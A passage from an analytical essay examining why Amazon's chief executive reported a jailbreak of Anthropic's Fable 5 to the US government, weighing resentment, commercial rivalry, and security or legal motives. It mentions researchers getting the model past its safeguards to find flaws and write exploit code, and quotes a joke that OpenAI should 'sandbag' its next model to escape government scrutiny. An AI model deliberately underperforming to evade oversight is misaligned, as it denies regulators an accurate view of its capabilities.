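The price might have been higher still without the shutdown, but there is little sign of lasting damage. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz considered this disappointing by Anthropic's standards, and he blamed unpopular models, strong competition from OpenAI and concerns about how Fable handles customers' data. He did not list the shutdown among the causes.

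Jassy knew none of this on 11 June, when Amazon held a stake worth well over $100 billion in a company that had just begun the process of going public. The success of the flotation makes the call look safe in hindsight, but it is poor evidence of what Jassy thought he was risking.

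## Gizmodo's explanation from resentment and bargaining

Gizmodo suggests that Jassy complained about Fable 5 because Anthropic had accepted a large investment from Amazon in April 2026 and then turned to other suppliers within weeks. On this account, he put Amazon's investment at risk either because he was angry or because he wanted to remind Anthropic how much it owed to Amazon.

### Petty, vindictive or pragmatic

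A single phone call could be petty, vindictive and pragmatic at once, though the subheading sounds like a choice between the three. A petty reaction is out of proportion to the slight that provoked it. A vindictive person means to hurt somebody in return for a wrong, which may have been serious. A pragmatic decision serves an end, in this case one of Amazon's, and doesn't require ill feeling.

If Jassy resented Anthropic's business with Google and wanted to make Anthropic suffer to discourage it from doing such business again, he would have been both vindictive and pragmatic. He would also have been petty if that business had hardly harmed Amazon.

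Calling Jassy vindictive requires different evidence from calling him petty. Whether he was vindictive depends on what he wanted to happen to Anthropic. If he wanted revenge, he would probably have singled the company out, exaggerated the danger and pressed for a ban. No published account describes him asking for a ban, and Herrera and Nolan report, without naming a source, that he told Bessent he was worried about every laboratory's models. Calling him petty would require some sign that he took offence, and that the grievance was too small to justify his reaction.

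Raising the models with the administration was pragmatic if Jassy could reasonably have expected to benefit from it. Gizmodo suggests the benefit was bargaining power over Anthropic, but avoiding legal trouble or holding back a competitor would also count. Jassy may therefore have been pragmatic even if the bargaining theory is wrong.

### Gizmodo's argument

Gizmodo first notes that Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and kept adding to it, most recently in April 2026. Less than a month later, Anthropic reportedly committed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud services and agreed to rent Colossus, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Gizmodo also cites an article in The Information as a sign that Anthropic tends to partner with companies "and then two-time them".

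Gizmodo then considers why Amazon would mind. It doubts that Amazon sees Anthropic as a rival, since Amazon has so much invested in Anthropic's success. It briefly mentions Amazon's own security products, but does not think Amazon expected to gain much of an advantage by temporarily blocking Anthropic. Google is certainly a rival, though, as both companies design their own AI chips and want outside customers for them. Anthropic had therefore taken Amazon's money and become a major customer of its competitor. Gizmodo concludes that Amazon "may also be firing a warning shot at its partner".

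Other outlets reported the contracts and the call, but Gizmodo inferred the link between them. It writes that the deals "surely did not thrill Amazon" but cites nobody with knowledge of Amazon's or Jassy's views. Herrera and Nolan interviewed more than half a dozen people on various sides of the affair and do not mention any such resentment. This is weak evidence against a grudge, because people close to Amazon would have had good reason to keep quiet about it. Without testimony of resentment, though, the theory rests entirely on the order of events and on how a company in Amazon's position might feel.

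Gizmodo also makes two factual mistakes that affect its argument. It says Amazon invested $25 billion in April, but Anthropic (2026) announced only $5 billion on 20 April, with another $20 billion possible later. Anthropic had therefore received a fifth of the money that Gizmodo says it "pocketed" before looking elsewhere.

Gizmodo's other mistake is to describe the shutdown as locking out anyone outside the United States, when Anthropic took the models offline for American users too. Anthropic lost every customer for its newest models, which is harder to see as a warning than the loss of only foreign customers would be.

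### The Google and SpaceX deals

Both deals are real, although the $200 billion figure is hard to confirm. It comes from The Information, which cited one person with knowledge of the deal when it reported on 5 May that Anthropic planned to spend about that much with Google over five years, starting in 2027. The companies had announced the deal in April without giving a price. Reuters repeated the figure on 5 May and reported that Anthropic had signed an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for several gigawatts of computing capacity.

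Anthropic's prospectus contains no matching number. Sean reports minimum spending of $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further capacity on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, but Zinner notes that Google is only one of the companies supplying that capacity. He could not establish whether the prospectus and the May report cover the same agreements. On these figures, the total could plausibly be $200 billion or much less.

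The SpaceX deal is much better documented. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported on 6 May that both companies had announced it without disclosing the terms. Two weeks later SpaceX published them in its share prospectus. According to the passage Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion over three years.

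Gizmodo is therefore right that news of both deals came within a month of Amazon's investment, but it treats the Google commitment as coming after that investment. According to Sean, Anthropic signed its hosting deal with Google in March, the month before the Amazon deal, and amended it several times up to October. The business relationship with Google therefore began before 20 April, though some of the spending may date from after then.

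Anthropic also had an urgent reason to buy computing power wherever it could. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Amodei said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter. Customers were complaining about usage limits, and SpaceX could provide more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month.

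Amazon was adding capacity too, but more slowly. In the April announcement, Anthropic expected "meaningful compute in the next three months" from Amazon and nearly one gigawatt by the end of the year. Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) also suggested that a "compute pinch" was behind the Google commitment. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months before he agreed to rent it his data centre, so Anthropic looks more like a company desperate for chips than one leaving an old partner for a new one it preferred. Amazon could still have resented the result, but it must have known about the shortage, because the April deal was meant to ease it.

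### What Amazon already knew

Anthropic's work with Google is unlikely to have surprised Jassy. Google was already one of Anthropic's main investors and, according to Nolan, owned roughly 14% of it. The two companies had also publicly expanded their chip partnership in October 2025, six months before Amazon bought its preferred stock in April. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes the chip deal as covering up to a million of Google's chips and costing tens of billions of dollars.

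Anthropic did not hide the arrangement when it announced the Amazon deal either. It called AWS its "primary" provider for training and for its most important workloads, which implies it had others. It mentioned a "diversified hardware strategy" that spread work across a range of chips, and advertised Claude as the only frontier model available on all three of the largest cloud platforms, including Google's. Jassy praised Anthropic's commitment to Amazon's chips in the same announcement.

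The size of Anthropic's commitment to Google may have surprised Jassy. On 20 April, Anthropic committed to spend about $10 billion a year on AWS. Fifteen days later, The Information's figure implied that Google would get about $40 billion a year. Even if Jassy expected Google to get a share, he might have been annoyed to learn from the press that it was four times as large as Amazon's. The gap in the minimum payments turned out to be much smaller. Sean calculates that they average $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11.0 billion for Amazon, but nobody outside the companies could have worked that out in June.

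Amazon's participation in the Series H funding round counts against the resentment theory. The round closed on 28 May, according to inter.capital, about three weeks after the news about Google and SpaceX. Amazon apparently did not have to take part. Cape Fear Advisors found in its first-quarter report that Amazon had an option, rather than an obligation, to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's future funding rounds.

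If Amazon had felt betrayed, it could have kept its money or made Anthropic offer something in return. But an investor can dislike a company's conduct and still want its shares, particularly when the price is rising this fast, and Amazon may have decided to invest before 5 May. Still, if resentment was the motive, Jassy must have approved the new investment, or at least let it go ahead, and then turned on Anthropic about two weeks later because of deals he had known about all along.

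### Google's chips and Amazon's

The competition over chips is the best part of Gizmodo's case because it gives Amazon a commercial reason to care where Anthropic runs its models. Most AI developers buy their chips from Nvidia. Google designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon designed Trainium partly so that they and their customers would depend less on Nvidia. Large AI developers have to adapt their software to a new type of chip, and few will do so unless others have shown that the chip works for training and running the best models.

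Anthropic provides that proof for both companies. It already used Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and in April it agreed to buy later generations up to Trainium4, with an option on those after that. Jassy said in the announcement that Anthropic's ten-year commitment reflected "the progress we've made together on custom silicon". Every large order Anthropic placed for Google's TPUs weakened that sales pitch a little, since Amazon's best-known chip customer evidently found Google's chips just as useful.

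But the call was a poor way to compete with Google. Amazon wants buyers to see that the best models run on Trainium, and the shutdown took two of those models off the market. The directive did not distinguish between chips or between cloud companies, so it gave Anthropic no reason to move work from TPUs to Trainium. The shutdown also threatened Google's stake in Anthropic, but it put more of Amazon's money at risk because Amazon's stake was larger.

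### The report about Anthropic's partners

Gizmodo uses The Information's article to present two contracts as part of a pattern of behaviour. That article is most likely *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*, which is about a different kind of partner. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* dates the report to 11 June and says it is about companies that build their own tools on Anthropic's models. These companies buy from Anthropic and had begun to worry because it was launching products that competed with theirs.

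The design software company Figma, for example, pulled out of the launch of Anthropic's Claude Design in April after learning that the tool would compete with its product, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic competes with the customers buying its AI models* (2026). The same summary mentions the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, the legal startup Harvey and the finance startup Rogo. It also reports that higher bills led firms such as Uber to limit their employees' use of Anthropic's models.

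Figma complains that Anthropic became its competitor, whereas Amazon's supposed complaint is that Anthropic bought computing from another company. Large customers ordinarily do this, and Anthropic had publicly disclosed it. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* includes investors among those pushing back against Anthropic but does not name Amazon. The article might make it easier to believe that Anthropic treats partners carelessly, but it is not evidence that Amazon felt mistreated. It appeared on the day of the call, so it is unlikely to have influenced Jassy.

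### Whether the call could work as a warning

A warning only changes somebody's behaviour if they know who sent it, what they did to provoke it and how to avoid another. Anthropic could probably guess who was behind the government's complaint, because Amazon had reportedly told it about the jailbreak. But nothing published suggests that Amazon connected the jailbreak with Google or SpaceX, and Amazon has not publicly confirmed the call.

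Public silence does not rule out a warning, since companies seldom threaten their partners openly and Jassy could have made his point to Amodei in private. But we would then expect some trace of a demand, such as a request to renegotiate a contract or a complaint to Anthropic about Google. Amazon stepped back from the talks that followed, and the government wanted a better classifier from Anthropic, not more orders for Trainium chips.

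Amazon also gave up control once it involved the government. A company that bargains with a threat normally wants to be able to withdraw it when the other side gives way. Jassy could not withdraw the directive, and he probably could not have persuaded officials to forget what he had told them. Fortune reported that he mentioned the jailbreak on a call scheduled for another purpose. If so, the remark looks more like sudden irritation than a planned warning, which would make it petty rather than pragmatic.

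However, the possible gain was not trivial. A 10% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon $19 billion. At AWS's operating margin of about 39%, Amazon would have needed roughly $49 billion of additional orders from Anthropic to earn that back. If Jassy put the chance of such a fall at one in ten, about $5 billion of orders would have been enough, and Anthropic was about to spend many times that with other suppliers. Taking the risk would therefore have been rational if he thought the call would win Amazon even a small part of this business, but it is hard to see why he would have thought so.

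Amazon had safer ways to apply pressure. It could have declined to join the May funding round, or offered Anthropic cheaper chips in exchange for a larger share of its spending. Amazon could not simply vote against Anthropic's management. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of the company's non-voting Class N stock as "primarily strategic business partners", and an investor without votes has more reason to look for influence elsewhere. But Amazon already had a strong bargaining position as a major supplier to a customer that was desperately short of computing.

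Gizmodo calls the warning shot "a reminder not to forget who's paying for dinner", which implies that Anthropic depended on Amazon's money. But Anthropic had promised to spend more than five times as much with Amazon as Amazon had invested in it.

### Where Anthropic spent its money afterwards

If the call was meant to bring Anthropic's business back to Amazon, it seems to have failed. Anthropic's commitments to other suppliers grew during the summer and autumn, while its commitment to Amazon stayed about the same.

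| Supplier | Public figure before the call | Anthropic's prospectus, October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than $100 billion over ten years | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | About $200 billion over five years, from one unnamed source | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033, plus part of the later chip capacity |
| SpaceX | Nearly $45 billion over three years | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |

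The change is clearest for SpaceX. Anthropic signed a series of deals with the company between May and October (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Zinner adds that the payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. That is about $37 billion a year, more than three times Amazon's average minimum. But the SpaceX contracts are easier to leave, because either side can cancel them on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

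Google's figures in the table come from different sources and may cover different agreements, so the apparent reduction may not be real. The two versions of the prospectus allow a fairer comparison. Google's minimum was about $114.5 billion in the version of 26 October and $121.3 billion in the amended version a week later. Amazon's was $110.0 billion in both.

Anthropic is also trying to rely less on all three of its large cloud suppliers. Forlini describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, through which Anthropic leases computing in data centres that other partners build and manage for it. Anthropic began signing contracts for this around the end of September and has agreed to pay about $125 billion in rent over five years. It explains in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers compete with it, might put their own computing needs first and could "gain insight" into its business. Companies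 routinely list even remote risks in a prospectus, so this doesn't show that Anthropic had Jassy's call in mind. But the chief executive of one supplier had just reported an Anthropic product to the government, which probably made Anthropic less keen to depend on suppliers that compete with it.

These figures don't establish what Jassy intended in June, because he may have made a threat that failed. Anthropic may also be spending more with Amazon than the required minimum. And Amazon may have had little spare capacity to sell, in which case Anthropic would have gone elsewhere regardless of how it felt. But the figures do rule out the simplest argument for the bargaining theory, that Amazon must have wanted a larger share of Anthropic's business because it ended up with one.

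### "Tattling", "snitching" and what an investor owes

Gizmodo's explanation relies heavily on the word "tattling". A child who tattles tells an adult about another child's minor offence to get them into trouble. Calling Jassy's actions tattling therefore assumes that the jailbreak was trivial and that he meant to do harm. But Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether it was trivial, and his intention is what is in question.

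Some Amazon employees used a similar word, joking that the company had "snitched", while others, according to Herrera and Nolan, regretted never getting to use Fable 5. A snitch betrays their own side, so the jokes suggest that some employees thought of Anthropic as being on Amazon's side, but not that they knew why Jassy made the call. David Sacks, defending the government's decision, said Amazon "came forward", which makes the company sound like a brave witness and is no more neutral than Gizmodo's wording.

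As an investor, Amazon probably didn't owe Anthropic its silence, though the charge of disloyalty also assumes that it did. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where directors and controlling shareholders owe a company a duty of loyalty, but a minority shareholder without votes, such as Amazon, generally does not.

A contract could have imposed a duty of confidentiality. Rijo found that large parts of the commercial agreements Anthropic published are blacked out, but the examples he lists are prices, revenue targets and capacity amounts, not rules about what Amazon may tell the government. How Amazon found the jailbreak would also matter. Its researchers did not need privileged access as an investor to test Fable 5, because the model was on sale to the public.

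If the flaw was dangerous, there was little ethical reason to stay silent. A carmaker's shareholder who discovers that its brakes fail may feel awkward about telling the safety regulator, but few people would call it a betrayal. If the flaw was as minor as Anthropic maintained, the call was less necessary, though still not obviously disloyal. Anthropic can't easily argue that the government should not hear about such findings, since it later promised to report significant jailbreaks to the government quickly.

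Anthropic could more fairly complain about the timing. Researchers who report a flaw usually give the developer a reasonable period to fix it before telling anyone else. Anthropic had at most two days before Jassy spoke to Bessent, which is very short for a flaw that took more than two weeks to fix to the government's satisfaction. But Jassy told officials in private and did not publish the method, so he did not give attackers a head start. His haste could mean that he was careless about Anthropic's interests, or that he thought the danger was too urgent to wait.

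## The explanation from commercial rivalry

Amazon may have stood to gain from Anthropic's trouble, which would have given Jassy a reason to want Anthropic slowed down even if he didn't resent it. Amazon sells its own security tools and AI models, has invested in Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, and is one of a few large technology companies that might benefit if governments restrict independent AI laboratories. Any of these interests could explain the call only if the expected gain outweighed the risk to Amazon's stake in Anthropic, which would lose about $1.9 billion for every 1 percent fall in Anthropic's value.

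### Amazon's own models and security tools

Gizmodo raises this possibility but doubts it. It notes that Anthropic markets its latest models on their ability to find software flaws, and that Amazon's own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are "all about spotting and patching vulnerabilities". Gizmodo doesn't name a product, but it most likely means AWS Continuum, which Amazon launched on 17 June, five days after the shutdown, or the older AWS Security Agent, which became part of Continuum.

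Continuum takes in the list of known flaws that a customer's security team has not yet dealt with and scans the customer's code for more. It then ranks them, placing a serious flaw in a program that nobody has deployed below a modest one in a system that attackers can reach. For each flaw near the top, Continuum builds a working attack in an isolated copy of the system to prove that the flaw can be exploited, and then proposes a fix. According to AWS (2026), the part that handles code was in "gated preview", so customers had to ask for access.

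Amazon was in this business before Fable 5 existed. SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Continuum to find and fix code vulnerabilities at machine speed* (2026) dates the first preview of Security Agent to December 2025. In May 2026, AWS added, at no additional charge, a review that checks a customer's entire codebase and suggests fixes for particular lines.

The rivalry argument assumes that a customer with access to Fable 5 would have less need of these tools. But AWS's announcement describes Continuum as "model agnostic", meaning that it uses several companies' frontier models and picks the best one for each job. If Anthropic's models are among them, the shutdown removed one of the product's components. AWS also says it built Continuum partly because models like Claude Mythos find flaws faster than security teams can sort and fix them. Better models from Anthropic should therefore increase demand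 for Continuum.

Fable 5 was a poor substitute for a security tool because its safeguards were meant to stop the public from using its full ability to find security flaws. Mythos 5 could do that work, but only Glasswing partners such as Amazon had access to it. When Anthropic released the preview version, AWS called it "a natural extension of the AI tools we already use".

The timing looks more suspicious, because Jassy warned the government about AI-assisted hacking six days before Amazon launched Continuum, a defence against it, and a public scare would have helped advertise the product. However, Amazon announced Continuum at a conference in New York and must have been preparing it well before Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Jassy also gave his warning in private, and Amazon would not confirm it when it became public. Continuum can have earned very little from the two weeks between its launch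 and Fable 5's return, because access to the main product was limited to customers who applied.

Amazon did get one small, lasting benefit. Anthropic's new classifier blocks more harmless requests than the old one, so some security work may move to other tools. Jassy is unlikely to have foreseen this or to have risked billions for it.

Amazon's general-purpose Nova models had even less to gain, because a customer who lost Fable 5 would probably have gone back to Opus 4.8 or tried OpenAI's best model. BriefGlance's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in OpenAI, Deepens AI Infrastructure Tie* reports that even Amazon's own consumer applications are to have customised models developed with OpenAI's help, alongside Nova.

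Amazon's gains from the cutoff were doubtful, and it lost a product. AWS had sold Fable 5 to its cloud customers since the day of its release. The Miami Herald's *Amazon CEO just made things uncomfortable for Anthropic* reports that an Amazon spokesperson confirmed the cutoff affected AWS too.

Amazon also helped to bring the model back. Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of AWS, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that its AI Red Team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable 5's protections, and that AWS was "eager to get Mythos-class models into the hands of defenders". By then Amazon had been described for more than two weeks as the company that informed on its partner, so it had reason to appear helpful. Still, a company that wanted a competing product off the market had no need to help improve that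 product's protections.

### The investment in OpenAI

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a much more serious competitor to Anthropic than Nova is. Amazon announced in February 2026 that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, far more than it had put into Anthropic. The size of the investments alone might suggest that Amazon had more to gain or lose from OpenAI.

Amazon agreed to invest only $15 billion of the $50 billion at first, though, and the other $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI* gives 31 March 2026 as the due date for the first payment and the end of 2028 as the deadline for the rest. GeekWire found that Amazon had blacked out the milestone that could oblige it to pay the $35 billion on five business days' notice. James, writing for Tom's Hardware, says the trigger is either OpenAI going public or achieving artificial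 general intelligence, but the redacted filing does not confirm this. Amazon therefore probably had $15 billion at risk in June and might later have to invest the rest.

Amazon had other interests in OpenAI's success. OpenAI promised to use two gigawatts of computing capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, and AWS became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. Jassy told CNBC that OpenAI would be "one of the very big winners", according to Amazon's website. If companies that lost Fable 5 moved to OpenAI, Amazon could profit as an investor, a chip supplier and a reseller.

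Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, joked in a post that OpenAI should "sandbag" its next model, or make it look weaker than it was, so that the government would leave the company alone and it could "gain massive market share". Mowshowitz, who reprinted the post that weekend, could not tell whether Patel was serious. The joke contains a real argument about what OpenAI stood to gain, but Patel did not mention Amazon. An argument about Jassy's motive has to show that Amazon would have gained overall.

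On the published figures, Amazon would have lost more on Anthropic than it gained on OpenAI. EcomCrew reports that Amazon invested in a $110 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. If all of that money is counted, OpenAI was worth $840 billion afterwards, and Amazon's $15 billion bought about 1.8% of it. Amazon's economic interest in Anthropic was nearly 20%. If the shutdown had cut Anthropic's value by 10%, or $96.5 billion, and all of that value had moved to OpenAI, Amazon would have lost about $19.0 billion on Anthropic and gained about $1.7 billion on OpenAI.

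If Amazon had already invested the full $50 billion at the February price, its stake in OpenAI would be about 6% and its gain $5.7 billion, still less than a third of the loss. With only its initial $15 billion invested, Amazon would have needed OpenAI to gain about $11 for every dollar Anthropic lost to break even. These percentages are approximate because both companies were issuing new shares, but no reasonable correction would close the gap.

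Little value seems to have moved between the two companies anyway. In *'SPAC King' Chamath Palihapitiya Says Frontier AI Labs Created A 'Total F***ing Mess'*, Malik (2026) cited Nasdaq Private Market estimates of $1.02 trillion for Anthropic and $818.5 billion for OpenAI on 23 June, when both Anthropic models were still offline. Anthropic was above its May funding price, and OpenAI was slightly below the $840 billion implied by its February round. Shares in private companies trade rarely, so some of the prices behind these estimates may predate the shutdown.

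Amazon's business as a reseller supports the theory only a little more. AWS already offered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its coding agent, Codex, through Bedrock, so a customer who gave up on Fable 5 could switch without leaving Amazon. That protected AWS's existing sales, but AWS gained new business only from customers who had previously bought Fable 5 from Anthropic directly or through another cloud company.

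Selling both companies' models also suits Amazon's strategy better than favouring one. According to a press report that AllMind summarised, AWS chief executive Matt Garman thinks AWS can manage the conflict of interest from investing in both, because it has long competed with its own partners. He expects customers to use several models together, perhaps one to plan a task and another to write the code. A cloud company that sells such combinations is worse off when a leading model becomes unavailable.

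Jassy was reportedly worried about every laboratory's models, including OpenAI's, which also fits poorly with the theory. Before that detail came out, Mowshowitz had guessed that Jassy was probably "mostly concerned in general" and that somebody had confused this with concern about one jailbreak, though he said he had no private information.

Jassy might have calculated that OpenAI was safe, since officials considered its models less capable than Mythos, but people in the industry were less confident. Mowshowitz argued that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws that had got Fable 5 restricted, and asked who would be next. Yo Shavit, who works at OpenAI, warned colleagues on visas to plan for losing access to the company's internal models within a couple of months. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think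 tank, expected future models from OpenAI and Google to be treated as potential security risks as well. He meant that users now had to worry about the government cutting off their access, not that the models were dangerous.

### Whether large technology companies gain from restrictions

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya made a broader argument on the *All-In* podcast of 19 June. According to Malik, he thinks the leaders of the AI laboratories have frightened the public with talk of catastrophe, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can take advantage of the resulting mistrust. They can tell governments that AI is safe only if providers check their customers' identities, monitor their use and keep records for auditors. Few companies can do all this on a large scale, so such rules would let a few providers dominate AI.

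This claim is about who benefits. In Malik's account, Palihapitiya blamed the laboratories for the situation and did not say that Jassy called Bessent to bring it about. The claim explains the call only if Jassy saw the advantage and acted on it.

The podcast was not a neutral setting for the argument, because one of its hosts, David Sacks, had publicly defended the government's decision and did so again in the same episode. Herrera and Nolan recount that in October 2025 he had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to its own advantage. Shortform's *World's First Trillionaire, Anthropic Fable Banned, The New Oligarchs, Iran Peace Deal* (2026) summarises the hosts as now arguing that warnings from Anthropic and others had enabled regulatory capture by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Both accusations put Anthropic at fault, which was convenient for Sacks as an adviser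 to the administration that had shut its models down, but this doesn't make Palihapitiya's economics wrong.

Some later events fit his prediction. When the government partly lifted the restrictions on 26 June, it restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, the sort of controlled access he described. The three companies he named also got a part in writing the industry's rules, since Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's work with them on jailbreak severity was to include a "shared playbook" for responding. However, Anthropic also got a part in writing those rules, and the hosts themselves had called for the industry to set its own safety standards.

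The directive did not give the big cloud companies the advantage the theory requires. Herzog wrote on 30 June that Fable 5 would return to Bedrock the next day, the same day Anthropic restored it elsewhere. If the cloud companies' ability to check customers had been worth much, AWS might have kept selling the model to verified Americans while Anthropic's own service was closed. AWS knew which companies it was selling to, but those companies could have foreign employees using the model.

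Anthropic was also an odd target. Palihapitiya expects the burden to fall on smaller AI developers and new cloud companies that cannot afford the checks. In June Anthropic was worth nearly a trillion dollars and could pay for any checks the government demanded. It already sold its models through all three of the large cloud companies, so they did not need a new law to become its distributors. The cloud companies also earn a great deal by renting computers to AI laboratories, and a laboratory that cannot sell its best models will eventually need fewer.

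Even if the large companies did gain as a group, Microsoft and Google would have enjoyed the same rules as Amazon without making the call, and with less money at risk in Anthropic. Lobbying for such rules through a trade association would have made more sense for Amazon, because it would have spread the burden and kept Amazon's name out of the newspapers.

Amazon may have had something to gain from customers' fear of losing a model. Chorzempa's point applies to any business that builds its software around a single AI developer. On Bedrock, a customer who loses one model can switch to another without changing cloud provider. The shutdown made that advantage clear to large American companies, and it would last long after Fable 5 returned. But Google and Microsoft sell competing developers' models too, so Amazon would have had to share this benefit as well. Jassy would also have needed to expect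 a shutdown dramatic enough to frighten customers, and a remark on a call about something else is weak evidence that he did.

The Miami Herald suggests that a cloud company also gains a new kind of power over the laboratories that depend on it if it can set off export controls by calling a cabinet secretary. That power would be useful in a negotiation, but only if the government listens. Officials were already so suspicious of Anthropic that Jassy's success is weak evidence of how they would treat a complaint against another laboratory.

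Five other, unnamed companies reportedly made calls, which could reflect a shared commercial interest or a shared worry. If the callers were mostly cloud companies and AI developers, the calls would look more like an industry trying to hold back its leader. Calls from banks or electricity companies would suggest real alarm, because those companies have to defend their systems against hackers and don't sell AI models.

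## The explanation from security, law and government customers

Jassy may have called Bessent because he thought Fable 5 was dangerous, or he may have been worried mainly about Amazon. If the company had kept its researchers' jailbreak from the government and somebody had then used it in an attack, officials would have wanted to know why Amazon had said nothing.

The two explanations need different evidence. Jassy can only have been sincerely alarmed if he believed the finding was serious. But he could have seen silence as risky even if he thought the jailbreak was trivial, if he expected somebody in government to take it seriously.

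### Sincere concern

Roytburg's "benefit-of-the-doubt view" is the simplest version of this explanation. The evidence for it comes from anonymous accounts of what Jassy told officials. Herrera and Nolan reported that he was worried about every laboratory's models. The Financial Times's sources similarly said that he raised "broader concerns about frontier-model capabilities" and did not focus on Anthropic, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The two accounts differ on how much he talked about the jailbreak, and they may come from the same people.

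Amazon also had a reason to take a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards seriously. It had been a Glasswing partner since April, so its staff had used Mythos Preview and knew what the classifiers were blocking. They could have seen a small failure as a sign of a larger one.

On the other hand, AWS apparently kept selling Fable 5 after the researchers found the jailbreak, since no published account mentions AWS suspending the model before Anthropic took it offline. A company that thinks a product is too dangerous to sell for another day would normally stop selling it. This suggests that Jassy thought the danger was worth reporting but not an emergency. The evidence is weak, however, because customers could have bought Fable 5 directly from Anthropic even if AWS had suspended it, and Amazon's contract may not have allowed it to suspend sales on its own.

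### A legal duty to report

Nobody appears to have identified a law or contract that required Amazon to tell the government about the jailbreak, and no prominent commentator seems to have argued that one existed. The possibility is still worth checking because company lawyers often advise reporting more than the law requires, and an executive order on AI security was only nine days old when Jassy spoke to Bessent.

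*Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, seems an unlikely source of a duty to report. The law firm Alston & Bird writes in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* that the order favours voluntary cooperation over mandates and expressly disclaims any authority to require licences for AI models. The order also calls for the Treasury secretary to form a "cybersecurity clearinghouse" that would coordinate the search for software flaws "in voluntary collaboration" with industry, according to the Reuters story in Aaj TV's *Trump signed order to promote advanced AI innovation and security* (2026).

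Older reporting rules do not fit well either. The Pentagon, for example, requires its contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. But that rule covers compromises of systems and data that matter to the military, and Amazon's researchers had only tested a product.

A contract might have required Amazon to tell the government, but the public can't check because Anthropic blacked out large parts of its agreements with Amazon. Amazon's lawyers might also have recommended telling the government without any duty to do so, and their advice would be confidential. But lawyers who want a record of a disclosure usually send a written notice to the responsible official. In Fortune's account, Jassy instead brought up the jailbreak on a call about something else. Amazon's written report, which according to Axios went to the administration on the Thursday night, is more like such a notice.

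### Liability for a model that AWS sold

Amazon was at risk as a seller of the models as well as an investor in Anthropic. If an AWS customer had used the jailbreak to break into a hospital's network, the hospital's lawyers would have asked what AWS knew about the weakness and when. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* called Amazon's position as both investor and cloud host awkward but drew no conclusion about lawsuits. No named commentator seems to have argued for the liability explanation.

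Calling Bessent would have been an odd way to deal with this risk. The hospital would have to show that AWS knew about a danger and failed to act reasonably, and the call is proof that Amazon knew. AWS could have protected itself better by suspending Fable 5 or adding a filter. Still, a company that has told both the developer and the government can at least say that it hid nothing, and a cautious executive might have called for that reason.

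### Amazon's standing with the government

The government is an AWS customer, and Amazon's statement about the affair mentions its public-sector customers. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon as one of four companies to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. A supplier that withheld a security finding might lose the government's trust, and earlier in 2026 the administration had dealt harshly with Anthropic, a supplier it distrusted.

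Mowshowitz gives the most detailed version of this explanation. An anonymous source told him that the White House had asked Amazon, and perhaps other companies, to test Fable 5. Amazon agreed "because you do what the White House asks" and happened to be the first to find a jailbreak. Mowshowitz adds that if Amazon wanted to curry favour, it made sense for Jassy to deliver the result personally to Bessent.

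If this is what happened, Amazon hardly needed another motive for the call, because staying silent would have misled the government about a test it had requested. Politico's source, who described Amazon as answering a request for feedback, gives the story some support. But Mowshowitz points out that it contradicts the Financial Times, and it is also hard to reconcile with a WIRED account he quotes, in which Amazon found the jailbreak through regular tests of software that runs on its systems. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune on 15 June that it was still unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards.

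Without a request, the commercial case is weaker than it looks. If Amazon had won the whole $9 billion contract and earned AWS's usual margin of about 39%, its profit would have been roughly $3.5 billion, less than it would lose from a 2% fall in Anthropic's value. The total at stake was larger, because Amazon has other federal contracts and a hostile administration could also hurt it outside cloud computing. But for the commercial case to hold, Jassy would have had to think that staying silent endangered a good part of that total.

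### How serious the finding was

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find flaws in software despite safeguards against such requests, and in one case to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

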